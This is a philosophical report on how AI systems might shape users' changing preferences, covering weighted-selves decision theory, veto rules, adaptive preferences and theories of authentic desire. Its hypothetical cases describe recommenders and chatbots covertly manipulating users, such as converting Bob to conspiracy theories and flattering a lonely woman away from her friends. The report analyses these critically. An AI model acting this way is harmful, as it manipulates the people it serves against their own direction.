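Cases of this kind go back to *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist 2006), which describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. Bykvist argues that prudence should consider how a person feels about a life while she is leading it, and ignore how she would have felt about it had she never led it. So she should compare how she would feel about marriage if she were married with how she would feel about single life if she were single. By the same standard, the man should not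 adopt, although all his selves prefer that he does.

This result is odd, and in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* Bykvist acknowledges a deeper difficulty behind such cases: we risk incoherence if we let a person's preferences determine which of two lives is better for her and also let her desires determine whether a life is good for her. Unhappy Parent partly illustrates why, since the man's comparisons all favour parenthood, but he would be much more attached to a childless life if he led one.

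### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that a person should combine the values of her past, present and future selves. Her present self makes the decision on behalf of them all, much as the head of an activist group decides for members with different aims. Each self puts a value on a whole possible life, which Pettigrew calls a local utility. The person then gives each self a weight and adds up the results. If a life *x* contains *n* selves, its global utility is

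G(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is the value that self *i* puts on the life, wᵢ is that self's weight, and the weights add up to 1. She should choose the life with the highest global utility, or the highest expected global utility if she isn't sure what will happen. Only the selves who exist in a life help to evaluate it, so the formula respects Bykvist's point about lives never led.

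Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, illustrate the formula with Anne, who used to dream of starting a family but would now rather travel. Past Anne values settling down at 2 and travelling at 1, and so will future Anne. Present Anne has the opposite values. If the past, present and future selves have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, settling down scores

0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4,

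and travelling scores 1.6, so Anne should travel. If she lowers her present self's weight to 0.4 and raises her future self's to 0.5, the two scores swap and she should settle down. With these values, present Anne gets her way only if she has more than half of the weight.

Much therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew sets only loose limits on them. A person must normally give every self some weight, though she may ignore one whose values she finds morally abhorrent. For example, someone who now thinks it is wrong to eat meat needn't give weight to the past self who enjoyed it. She may owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to the future selves whom the decision will affect most. Beyond that, she may favour the selves she identifies with or treat all her selves alike. Strohmaier and Messerli worry that these limits won't always fix the weights precisely enough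 to settle a choice. They also point out that the limits bring moral considerations into a theory of how to pursue one's own ends.

Pettigrew again judges a nudge from the person's point of view both before and after it, but now by global utility. The nudge must lead to a life with a higher global utility by the weights she uses beforehand and by those she uses afterwards. If the man in Unhappy Parent gives his present self three quarters of the weight, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Staying child-free scores 120, because he would value that life at 120 throughout, so the nudge fails. Adopting would score higher only if he gave his future self less than about 7 per cent of the weight.

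The account gives less protection to the contented father in Happy Parent, whose case Pettigrew had used against Thaler and Sunstein. Suppose that before the nudge he values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he was a father. With the same weights, adopting scores 38 and staying child-free scores 12. Pettigrew accepts that the government may then nudge him to adopt. The nudge would be ruled out only if the man gave his future self less than a thirtieth of the weight. Anyone who objected to the nudge because it pushed him towards a goal he didn't have will probably still object.

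### Comparing one self with another

That result depends on the figure of 128, and it isn't obvious what that figure means. In Unhappy Parent, suppose the father's values were 120 for parenthood and 80 for a child-free life, instead of 12 and 8. He would still prefer parenthood in the same proportion. But adopting would score ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 120 = 126, which is more than 120, so the man should adopt. The formula gives no definite answer unless there is a fact about whether fatherhood has made his life worse or has only changed the scale he uses.

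Strohmaier and Messerli discuss a version of this problem that the philosopher Isaacs raised against another of Pettigrew's proposals, which draws on other people's utilities. Averaging such figures requires a richer notion of utility than decision theorists usually assume. Pettigrew thinks the problem is easier within one life, because a person's future self has far more insight into her past selves than into other people's minds. This is plausible for Anne, who can remember wanting a family. But Strohmaier and Messerli observe that Pettigrew follows Parfit in treating the difference between oneself and someone else as a matter of degree. Comparing utilities therefore gets harder the more a person's selves differ, and an AI's influence matters most when it makes them very different.

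### Selves who are easy to please

Even if selves can be compared, an AI that maximises the weighted sum also has some control over which selves the sum includes. Pettigrew's theory is mainly about a person choosing her own future, and she has no obvious reason to turn herself into someone who is pleased with everything. An AI that searches for the highest total does have a reason to change her in that way.

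The man described earlier has two selves that both want the AI to do nothing, although his influenced self gives higher scores to everything. Over two steps, his original self values being left alone at 10. If the AI influences him once and then stops, his original self values this at 5 and his influenced self values it at 45. With equal weights, influencing him scores 25 and leaving him alone scores 10. The AI should influence him whenever the influenced self has more than an eighth of the weight.

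The influenced man would have valued being left alone at 50. But he doesn't exist in the history where he is left alone, so his opinion of it doesn't count. Bykvist's principle gave a sensible answer about parenthood, but here it excludes the only comparison the man could use to object.

The same thing happens to Bob. If the system shows him conspiracy content at every step, natural Bob's horror and influenced Bob's delight are equally strong, and converting him scores higher than leaving him alone once influenced Bob has more than 55 per cent of the weight. If each step's self has equal weight, influenced Bob has half the weight over two steps and two thirds over three. So the system leaves Bob alone over two steps and converts him over three, as it did when each self scored only the steps he lived through.

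Pettigrew notes a related problem from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 is harmless if every possible life contains the same number of selves, but otherwise it resembles judging a population by its average welfare, which he considers implausible. Dropping the requirement would not help here, because an AI could then raise the total just by adding contented selves.

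### Discounting the selves an AI creates

Pettigrew's account offers some protection against this. Natural Bob may find a conspiracy theorist so alien that he gives that possible self very little weight. A nudge must be acceptable by the weights Bob uses beforehand, so natural Bob can then block his own conversion, whatever influenced Bob would say later. This works with the scores above, but a self with any weight at all can still decide the result if he is pleased enough, as the contented father shows.

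Bob may also never have thought about the weights. In that case, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only on strong evidence that the person would set weights that favour it, both before and after the nudge, because he thinks a government shouldn't shape its citizens' ends in ways they wouldn't choose themselves. He suggests that this may apply to any actor with great power over people's lives. A company whose assistant talks to millions of people every day is plausibly such an actor. But this is a limit on what powerful actors may do, and it would hold even if every self's utility were known and comparable.

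A more direct reply is to give no weight to selves that the AI created. Identifying those selves requires working out who Bob would have become without the system. If there was a 30 per cent chance that he would have become a conspiracy theorist anyway, it seems arbitrary to ignore influenced Bob completely, and a weight of 0.3 looks fairer. But a rule that weights each self by the chance that it would have existed anyway, and applies those weights at each step, is the natural-shifts objective. The reply therefore turns this view back into the previous one about the no-influence self. It also gives no weight to the pupil whose AI tutor taught her to enjoy mathematics, or to energised Diana. The penalised recommender described earlier was a compromise, since it couldn't change two of the three selves whose scores it added up.

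Alternatively, every possible self could evaluate every history, including those in which that self never exists, so that the AI can't choose which selves count. With equal weights, this protects the man whose selves both want to be left alone, because his influenced self's score of 50 now counts. But it makes things worse for Bob. Over three steps, natural Bob gives being left alone a score of 30 and influenced Bob gives it −300, for a total of −270, while their scores for conversion sum to 0. The system would therefore convert Bob to satisfy a conspiracy theorist who would never exist if it left him alone.

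### A veto for every self

Carroll and colleagues also consult every self that the AI could bring about, but they don't add up the scores. Each self instead gets a veto over anything worse than inaction. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that a self with cognitive state θ expects from policy π. The policy is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing) for every reachable θ.

Doing nothing always meets this condition, so the rule needs a second part to keep the AI from always doing nothing. Among the policies that meet the condition, the AI must choose one that is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other policy is better for one self without being worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call the combined rule ParetoUD. It doesn't require comparing one self's scores with another's, so it avoids the problem of scales.

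The rule does allow some influence. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to do either, or leave things as they are. The cook would rather be a cook and the teacher would rather be a teacher, but both of them and the undecided Taylor think that staying undecided is worst. Both kinds of persuasion therefore pass, and both are efficient, so the rule doesn't determine which the AI should use. Carroll and colleagues suggest that methods from social choice theory could share out the gains fairly, but some of these methods would require comparing the selves' scores again.

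Inaction is the only policy that passes in Bob's case. Each time the system shows him conspiracy content, natural Bob gets −100 for that step instead of 10, so his total falls by 110. If the system shows the content *k* times in *H* steps, his total is 10H − 110k, which is less than the 10H he gets from inaction whenever *k* is more than zero. Even a small chance of showing it once lowers his expected total, so he vetoes every policy that might show it.

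Influenced Bob dislikes inaction just as strongly, scoring it at −100 a step, but he can't veto it because it is the default against which every other option is compared. If the default were a feed that showed conspiracy content at every step, the positions would be reversed, because influenced Bob would lose 200 for each step without the content and would veto any change. When the selves disagree this sharply, the rule preserves whatever default the designer has chosen. Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule is conservative, and add that if a system can do nothing that all of a person's selves would accept, its developers might reconsider whether to build it.

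That is good advice for a system that spreads conspiracy theories. It is less convincing for Diana's trainer, which must also do nothing because her case has the same figures. A more capable AI may also be less able to help. If it could also turn Taylor into someone content to stay stuck, that self would veto both careers because it would be reachable, even if the AI did not intend to create it.

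The veto also fails in Unhappy Parent, as asking twice did. All the selves in that case prefer parenthood to staying child-free, so none of them would veto a nudge towards adoption. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a man drinks too little water. According to their analysis, ParetoUD has the AI frighten him into aiming for three units a day, an outcome they find hard to assess. His anxious self is worse off than his original self was, but presumably he would be just as anxious if he drank less, so his anxiety doesn't count against the policy that caused it. Pettigrew's sum can include that kind of loss, since it compares how people value the lives they actually lead. But this also means that an AI can raise the sum by creating selves who are easy to please.

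### What Alice's selves would allow

On Pettigrew's account, the assistant would need to know how much weight Alice gives the self who no longer minds about her diet. Her first instruction is good evidence of this, because it gave that self very little say over what she eats. By the weights Alice used beforehand, soothing her is justified only if the contented Alice would value her life enormously more. There may also be an older Alice whose health has suffered. She has a claim to extra weight because the decision affects her so much, and she may well wish the assistant had kept encouraging her.

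Under the veto rule, the Alice who asked for help blocks both the soothing and the fast-food order if she scores them below inaction. But the assistant can produce the contented Alice, so that Alice has a veto too. If she would rather have no assistant than one that keeps urging her to eat well, she blocks the encouragement. The assistant then does nothing, and Alice doesn't get the help she asked for because the assistant could have talked her out of wanting it.

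## Preferences adapted to limited options

Consulting more of Alice's selves helps little if her assistant can shape what each of them wants. Some philosophers therefore look at how a preference arose before asking which self should decide. Many start from the fable of the fox and the sour grapes.

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to criticize utilitarians who judge how to share things out by how well people's wants are satisfied. By that standard, nobody loses if the fox gets no grapes, because he doesn't want any. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them, so whoever keeps them from him can't fairly give his indifference as the reason.

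This objection applies to one use of the fox's preference. It doesn't imply that anyone should feed him grapes against his will. Some of the later disagreement about adaptive preferences seems to come from confusing whether a preference can be used in this way with whether it may be overridden.

### Sour grapes, learning and character planning

Preferences can change with circumstances in several ways, and Elster finds only some of them suspect. Mongin (1991), in a critical survey of Elster's work, mentions a nostalgic farmer who returned to the countryside after working in the city. The farmer may have learned by comparison that country life suits him, or he may just be used to it. Learning and habit look alike to an observer, and both can produce lasting changes. Sour grapes are easier to reverse, since the fox would probably find that he had wanted the grapes all along if he could reach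 them.

The most important contrast Elster draws is between the fox's change of mind, which happens without his noticing, and character planning, in which a person knows that her options are limited and sets out to want things she can have. Stoics and Buddhists recommend character planning. Elster also expects that someone who plans her character will tend to think better of what she can get, while the fox thinks worse of what he can't get, often by more than he needs to. Mongin doubts that ordinary utility theory can express this difference, because it has no zero point that would distinguish valuing one option more from valuing another less.

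A person can plan a change in himself and still leave it to a process he doesn't control. For example, a soldier who asks to be sent to the front deliberately limits his own options, and he may also hope that combat will make him braver.

Elster thinks sour-grapes preferences lack authority because they aren't autonomous. He treats autonomy as the standard for desires, much as being based on evidence is the standard for beliefs. But he never finds a definition of autonomy that satisfies him, so he settles for calling a desire autonomous if none of the distorting processes on his list produced it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, objects that this is circular, since we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why sour grapes belong on the list.

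Elster does suggest some formal tests. A person fails the first if her strict preference between two things reverses when her set of available options changes. The second lets us presume that she is autonomous if the thing she wants most is out of her reach, since she evidently hasn't adapted her wants to her options. Mongin points out that the tests conflict in one of Elster's own examples, the Industrial Revolution. People in the new industrial society could imagine a fairer version of it, so they wanted something they couldn't have and passed the second test. But imagining the fairer society lowered their opinion of the one they had, which they had ranked above the old way of life and now ranked below it, so they failed the first.

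### Satisfaction among people who expect little

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. They argue against using satisfaction as the measure because people adapt to deprivation. Someone who has long been poor, ill or subordinate may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and would then report being fairly satisfied with her life. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* says such people have a higher level of subjective well-being than their circumstances warrant. This idea is wider than Elster's, which covers only an unconscious response to the discomfort of wanting what one can't get, because Sen also includes deprived people who may never have wanted more.

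The argument also applies to a company that judges its AI system by user ratings. People who have come to expect little from the system, or from anything else, may rate it highly.

Nussbaum accepts that some adaptation is good for people, such as when children get over wishing they could fly. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, builds a broader defence of adaptation on cases like this. He uses the term "Hellenistic adaptation", after the Stoics and Epicureans, for dropping a desire because it is unlikely to be fulfilled and keeping it only makes the person unhappy. This spares her disappointment, anxiety and wasted effort, and it may prompt her to think about what is worth wanting. The fox, by contrast, comes to believe without evidence that the grapes are sour. He would have made no mistake if he had just stopped wanting them.

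Breakey also distinguishes adaptation from resignation. A resigned person is unhappy and still has her old desires, but she has learned that nothing she does will help, or that her wishes don't count. Someone who looked only at behaviour might miss the difference, because a user who has given up asking for something can leave the same record as one who no longer wants it.

### Two women who wanted to be surgeons

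Suppose Maya and Joan both want to be surgeons. Maya develops an incurable tremor. Joan's hands are steady, but the only hospital that could train her refuses to train women. Both become pharmacists, and ten years later each says sincerely that she would rather be a pharmacist than a surgeon. Most people will feel that something is wrong in Joan's case but not in Maya's, yet it is surprisingly hard to find the problem in Joan's preference itself.

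Colburn distinguishes sour grapes from character planning by how the preference came about. He takes autonomy to mean deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and he argues that covert influence undermines it. An influence is covert if it could no longer correctly explain what a person wants once she was aware of it. The fox can't sincerely believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because they are out of reach. But someone who has planned her character can know how her preferences changed and still hold them, so Colburn can explain why character planning is acceptable and sour grapes are not.

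His test divides people, but not along the line between Maya and Joan. If Maya has come to believe, only because she can't do surgery, that it is dull work for vain people, she is covertly influenced even though nobody has done anything to her. If Joan reasons that the hospital will never take her and deliberately learns to love pharmacy, she passes the test. The philosopher David Zimmerman worries about a similar gap in Elster's account. A person with very few options might consciously get rid of every desire that makes her unhappy. Zimmerman calls this self-abnegation, and it would be odd to praise it as good planning.

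Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, thinks that many of the preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. In his view, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on examining it, even if she never does examine it, and regardless of how she acquired it. In a reply two years later, *Colburn on Covert Influences*, he argues that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences that people form covertly.

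Breakey's example of Amy supports his view. Her parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing because of how she came to love it would harm her again.

Maya and Joan both pass Bruckner's test if they would stand by their choice on reflection. That seems right as a guide to how their friends should treat them, since it would be insulting to tell Joan that she doesn't really like her job. But her endorsement says nothing in favour of the hospital. It also depends on what she reflects on. If she has never heard of a woman surgeon, she may endorse pharmacy because she can't picture the alternative. (Whether approval that the restriction itself produced is evidence of anything is a further problem for the test.)

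The philosopher Serene Khader looks at what the person prefers. She worries about preferences that conflict with basic flourishing and that people formed in conditions bad for flourishing, where there is reason to think they would change their minds in better ones. Working as a pharmacist doesn't conflict with anyone's basic flourishing, so neither Maya nor Joan has such a preference. If Joan had instead come to think that women need less food or medical care than men, Khader could object even if Joan had thought it over carefully and knew where the idea came from. Colburn and Bruckner can't easily do that. But Khader has to say what basic flourishing includes, and her standard misses lesser restrictions, such as the loss of one good career among several.

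Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, puts the requirements on a person's options instead. She wants to criticise injustice without disrespecting the people who live with it. On her approach, a critic can say that Joan should have had better options without saying that anything is wrong with liking pharmacy. However, Maya lost the same option. If all that matters is having a decent range of careers, both women may have one. To treat them differently, the critic must also consider why each woman lacks the option.

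The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks the discussion of adaptive preferences focuses on the wrong feature. He argues that if the usual examples are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive, though he takes no position on whether they are troubling. The cases of Maya and Joan make his argument plausible. Both adapted to the same loss and ended up with the same preference, so adaptation can't be what distinguishes them. The hospital would also have wronged Joan if she had never adapted and had spent ten years wishing she were a surgeon.

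Dorsey is probably right that being adaptive is not a defect in a preference, but Elster's original argument doesn't depend on that being a defect. If the hospital defended its policy by pointing out that Joan is happy as a pharmacist, the fact that she adapted would be a good reply, because the policy helped to produce the happiness the hospital cites. Nobody has to defend Maya's tremor, so nobody uses her contentment to defend it.

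### Bad for the earlier self, good for the later one

Terlazzo also considers cases where adaptation is a transformative experience in Paul's sense. She concludes that the same adaptive preference can then be bad for the person from an earlier point of view and good for her from a later one.

Suppose that ten years in pharmacy have changed what Joan cares about most, and that ten years in surgery would have changed her just as much in another direction. The following figures are invented and assume that we can compare how well her life goes for her in each case.

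| What happens to Joan | How good the result is for her |
|---|---|
| She trains as a surgeon and comes to love surgery | 100 |
| She becomes a pharmacist and comes to love pharmacy | 70 |
| She becomes a pharmacist, comes to love it, and then has to switch to surgery | 40 |

Before either change, Joan is choosing between two ways of becoming someone new. Surgery would give her 100 and pharmacy 70, so pharmacy, the adaptive path, is worse for her. Ten years later, she has become someone who loves pharmacy. Staying gives her 70 and switching gives her 40, so pharmacy is now better for her. Both conclusions can be true because the first comparison is between two transformations, and the second is between two jobs for someone who has already been through one of them.

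Terlazzo argues that both conclusions hold on all the most widely defended theories of well-being. They are easiest to accept if a good life consists of getting what one wants or enjoying oneself, since the later Joan both wants and enjoys her work. They are harder to accept on theories that count some things, such as achievement, as good for a person whether or not she wants them. If surgery is a greater achievement than pharmacy, it presumably remains one after Joan loses interest in it. A defender could answer that people benefit much less from goods they don't care about.

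The second comparison also assumes that Joan won't be transformed again. If retraining would gradually turn her into someone who loves surgery, with a result of 90, she would face a new choice between transformations, and staying would no longer be better for her. No one would be entitled to retrain her against her will, but her present contentment doesn't show that it is too late to offer her retraining.

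This makes the dispute between Elster and Bruckner look smaller. Bruckner can be right that Joan should now pursue what she likes, even if Elster is right that her liking it doesn't justify the policy that left her with nothing else. Similarly, Breakey accepts that people's adapted preferences can be autonomous and can properly guide their own lives, but he is wary of giving those preferences certain roles in politics.

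### A taste for what the feed offers

Recommenders narrow people's options less obviously than the hospital does. Imagine a man who used to listen mainly to opera. His streaming service makes more money from quiet background music, and its recommender gradually stops showing him anything else. Two years later, he picks background music without prompting and finds opera exhausting.

Opera is still in the catalogue and the man has never concluded that he can't have it, so he isn't quite like the fox. It has just stopped coming to mind. His new taste may be a habit, or he may have learned something about what he enjoys. One way to apply Elster's first test is to put opera back among his recommendations for a few months. If he soon ranks it first again, the service's records of his taste largely reflected what it had been recommending. If he doesn't, habit and learning both remain possible. The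 test can also mislead in the other direction, because a recommender that introduced him to wonderful music he had never heard might reverse his rankings too, and there would be nothing wrong with that.

The closest case in Colburn's paper comes from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and people come out wanting ice cream. If they later learn about the frames and still want it, they either have their own reasons for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone no longer explain a sincere preference.

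The man's taste in music seems more likely to survive his learning where it came from. He could happily admit that he likes background music because he has heard so much of it, just as people admit that they love the songs of their youth because they grew up with them. The influence was hidden from him, but it didn't have to be, so by Colburn's definition it probably wasn't covert. In Crisp's more ordinary example, cosmetics sell because advertising has linked them to an unconscious desire for adventure. A recommender could work in the same way, for instance by linking a product to a user's fear of being left out, and the link would look silly to the user if anyone spelled it out.

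Under Bruckner's test, the service may keep playing background music if the man would endorse his taste on reflection, which he very likely would. Khader would have no reason to object, since nobody needs opera to flourish. Terlazzo's focus on options leads to a more useful criticism, because it concerns the range of music within his reach rather than his taste. Dorsey's argument shifts attention away from adaptation altogether, perhaps to the fact that the service chose his options for its own profit.

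These answers are mostly compatible. If the man asks for background music tonight, the service should play it. But it shouldn't treat two years of his listening as proof that he never wanted anything else, and it could easily show him a wider range of music. His case is a poor example of Terlazzo's argument about transformation, because a change in musical taste rarely changes a person's core preferences.

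### Company that is easier than people

A companion chatbot is more likely to affect what someone cares about most. Suppose a woman talks to one every evening and gradually comes to prefer it to her friends, whom she now finds tiring. In one version, an illness keeps her at home and few people visit. In the other, she is healthy, but the chatbot has encouraged her to skip evenings out.

If illness really has put most friendships out of her reach, she may be wise to stop longing for them. Breakey would call this Hellenistic adaptation. She would be more like the fox if she decided that friendship had never been worth having. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes another error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind a new preference. For example, she may once have valued her friends because they understood her. If she now says the chatbot understands her, but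 means only that it agrees with her, she is using her old reason for something it doesn't support.

In the second version, the chatbot's influence was covert in Colburn's sense if it flattered her and the flattery worked only because she took it for an honest opinion. But Colburn would still count covert influence as character planning if the person had chosen it, for example if someone who had failed to change herself openly went to an expert at changing people's preferences covertly. A woman who asked a chatbot to help her feel less dependent on other people's company might qualify, but Alice wouldn't, because she never asked her assistant to soothe her.

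Bruckner's test gives the woman's preference authority in both versions if she would endorse it on reflection. Khader has more reason to object here than in the music case, because a life with almost no friends plausibly conflicts with basic flourishing. Her objection also applies to both versions, so it gives a good reason to help the woman see more people but doesn't explain well what the chatbot did wrong. Dorsey's approach explains that better. Encouraging a lonely person to give up her friends would be wrong even if she never came to like the result, and in that case it might well hurt her more.

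After several years, the change may have become transformative. If the company then shut the service down overnight because it thought she should never have become so attached to it, she could be left with neither the friends she has lost nor the companion she now prefers. By Terlazzo's reasoning, keeping the chatbot may be better for her now, although her earlier self would have been better off if the chatbot had told her to go out.

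## Preferences changed by a process the person directs

When a person's preferences change, her earlier and later selves disagree about what to want, but they may agree that nobody should drug her, lie to her or hide the alternatives. If they do, we can judge what an AI did to her without deciding which self is right about the preference. Similarly, a voter whose party loses an election can still accept the winners' right to govern, because she judges the election by how officials ran it and not by who won.

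This can also distinguish two cases with the same figures. Suppose Diana hired her AI trainer to push her on days when she was too tired to want to exercise, while nobody asked Bob whether he wanted to see conspiracy theories. In that case, Diana chose how she would change and Bob didn't.

### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to explain what makes a desire a person's own without considering how the person came to have it. People want things, but they also want to have some desires and not others. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

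Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the craving. The first hates his addiction and sides with his desire to abstain, so when he gives in, he can truthfully say that he acted against his will. The second never thinks about which desire he wants to win. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks this willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have refused it, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

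One objection to giving the higher desire this authority is that it is only another desire, which might itself need approval from a still higher one. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no question of further approval arises.

But someone else can also produce the commitment. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) describes Beth, whose manipulators make her want to study and also make her want to have that desire. She endorses the desire, yet she doesn't seem responsible for it. Influenced Bob is in much the same position, since he is glad to believe what he believes.

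Frankfurt accepts this consequence. He says that if somebody had deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both might be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment. This is defensible as an account of responsibility. If Bob harasses his neighbours over a conspiracy theory, he can't put all the blame on the system that showed it to him. But whether the system may treat Bob's approval as permission for what it did to him is a separate question. On Frankfurt's account, whoever created the addict still has to answer for it, even if the addict is pleased.

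### Learning where a desire came from

The philosopher John Christman takes the desire's history into account. In an early version of his theory, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), he asked whether the person resisted the desire as it developed, or would have resisted if she had paid attention. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he asks instead whether she would feel deeply alienated from the desire if she thought about it knowing how it arose. A person is alienated from a desire if she feels it as an outside constraint and wants to be rid of it.

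Christman gives the example of a woman who is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, which she has blocked from memory. If she would disown the cause on learning this, her devotion isn't autonomous. Someone else may think her parents were too strict but still accept the character they gave her, and Christman counts that character as her own. His test therefore depends on whether she accepts the desire, even if she objects to how she got it. Colburn's test for covert influence depends instead on whether the influence could still explain her desire once she knew of it.

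Christman adds that the imagined reflection must not be rigged to produce a particular answer. This rules out reflection by someone who is drugged or intimidated, or whose education gave her almost no chance to question what she was told.

The philosopher Alfred Mele presents a harder case in *Manipulated Agents* (2019). Chuck has worked at becoming cruel and feels no remorse when he murders someone. Sally has always been kind, but neuroscientists alter her brain so that her values exactly match Chuck's, and she commits a murder too. Anyone who looks only at what people currently want, and want to want, has to treat Chuck and Sally alike. Mele treats them differently. According to Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, Mele holds that people are morally responsible for an action only if nobody manipulated them into it in a similar way.

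In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) doubts that Christman can tell such people apart, because a person's response to her history depends on her present values. Sally would judge the neuroscientists by the values they gave her, and might well admire their work. Christman could reply that her new values distort her reflection. But Chuck's values presumably guarantee that he approves of himself too, so the reply works only if it matters how each of them acquired those values.

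For Mele, how a person acquired a value bears directly on whether it is authentically her own. As Weimer explains Mele's view, it isn't if the value arose in a way that bypassed her control over her mental life and she is now practically unable to shed it. That control includes her ability to assess and revise her principles. Mele makes an exception for bypassing that she arranged herself. So if a man who wishes he liked mushrooms had someone hypnotize him into liking them, the taste would still be his own.

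### Working towards a value one only partly grasps

So far, this report has mostly discussed preference changes that happen to a person. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) instead describes people who set out to acquire new values, a process she calls aspiration.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, retells Callard's example of two students in a music class, whom he names Brad and Jane. Brad only wants a good grade. Jane wants one too, but she also hopes to come to love music for its own sake, and she would turn down an easy way to get the grade if it didn't help her do that. She can't yet explain what is so good about music, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. Her reason for listening is partly something she cares about now and partly something she will understand only once she has changed. Callard calls this kind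 of reason proleptic.

It is not obvious how Jane could bring about such a change herself. Callard adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Jane's love of music follows from values she already has, she isn't becoming anyone new. If it doesn't follow from them, it looks like something that happened to her. Callard answers that Jane looks up to the music lover she is trying to become and judges her present efforts by what that person would understand, rather than designing her future self to suit her present values. Paul's prospective parent decides whether to find out who she will be, whereas Jane has to work for months or years to become a music lover.

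Callard also thinks endorsement can't create a value, because people can only endorse things using values they already have. If Jane concludes that she ought to love music, she has formed an opinion about herself but still doesn't love music. Parents, teachers and lovers can transform a person, but Callard says they usually need that person to take part. An AI could help Jane in the same way, by choosing recordings and explaining what to listen for, but it couldn't do the aspiring for her.

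Katsafanas doubts that any of this requires a special kind of reason. He used to hate running but liked being outdoors and liked a challenge, so he kept running until he loved it for itself. His ordinary reasons grew stronger and more numerous as it got easier. He may well be right, but he agrees that people sometimes deliberately change what they value, which is the only claim of Callard's that the present view relies on.

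A more serious difficulty is that a cult recruit may also be working towards something she only partly grasps. She goes to the meetings, struggles with the teachings and looks up to members who seem to understand them. If the cult controls everything she hears, her effort doesn't make the result her own.

### Three people who come to love jazz

The AI researcher Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A change is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new values are. In *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, she illustrates the idea with three people who come to love jazz.

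Daniel is so bored by jazz that he falls asleep at a concert. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and converts its members with psychological techniques and mind-altering substances. Finley has no particular opinion of jazz until a recommender shows Finley a stream of videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, reading books about jazz and going to concerts.

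Since all three now love the same music, any objection to Elsa's conversion has to be about how it happened. Ammann proposes that a change is legitimate to the degree that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have gone to the first meeting freely, but the cult then made it hard for her to leave. Ammann finds Finley's case ambiguous. Watching videos is much less coercive than being drugged by a cult, but Finley didn't seek the change, the company had commercial reasons for recommending the videos, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

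The table applies each philosopher's test to the three of them. Only the last row reports verdicts from the person who proposed the test.

| Test | Daniel | Elsa | Finley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: wants to have the desire | Yes | Yes, once converted | Yes |
| Christman: would keep it on learning its history | Yes | Unclear, since the cult may have rigged her reflection | Probably |
| Mele: no bypassing, or can still shed it | Yes | Only if she can still shed it | Probably |
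| Ammann: directed the change and could alter its course | Yes | Largely not | Partly |

Ammann's requirement that a person can stop is too strict if it applies at every moment. Nobody can pause parenthood after a month to reconsider, and a patient can't reverse an operation halfway through. In such cases, it seems enough that the person knew beforehand that they couldn't turn back and chose to go ahead. Ammann accepts that her standard will sometimes forbid good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful by pressing a button.

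She is just as concerned about AI that keeps people as they are. Suppose George asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby, and it chooses from a fixed record of what he already values. He may never get the kind of inkling that sent Daniel back to the concert hall. Nobody has manipulated George, but the assistant has made him less likely to direct a change in his own preferences. A defender of the earlier self would struggle to object, because the assistant is faithfully serving George's existing preferences.

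### An adviser that asks what changed

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) considers how an AI adviser should respond when its user's values seem to shift. He imagines an adviser that keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and gives advice meant to bring her closer to that person.

Suppose a person who aspires to be a vegetarian asks her AI adviser whether to eat the meat that a generous host has offered her. The adviser reminds her of her aspiration, and she replies that it isn't hers. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed, or she may still hold the value and be making excuses because the food smells good. If the adviser sticks to its old model of her, which Lang calls dropping anchor, it may ignore a real change. If it accepts whatever she says, which he calls chasing the horizon, it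 may indulge every passing temptation. Lang calls this dilemma the Anchoring Problem.

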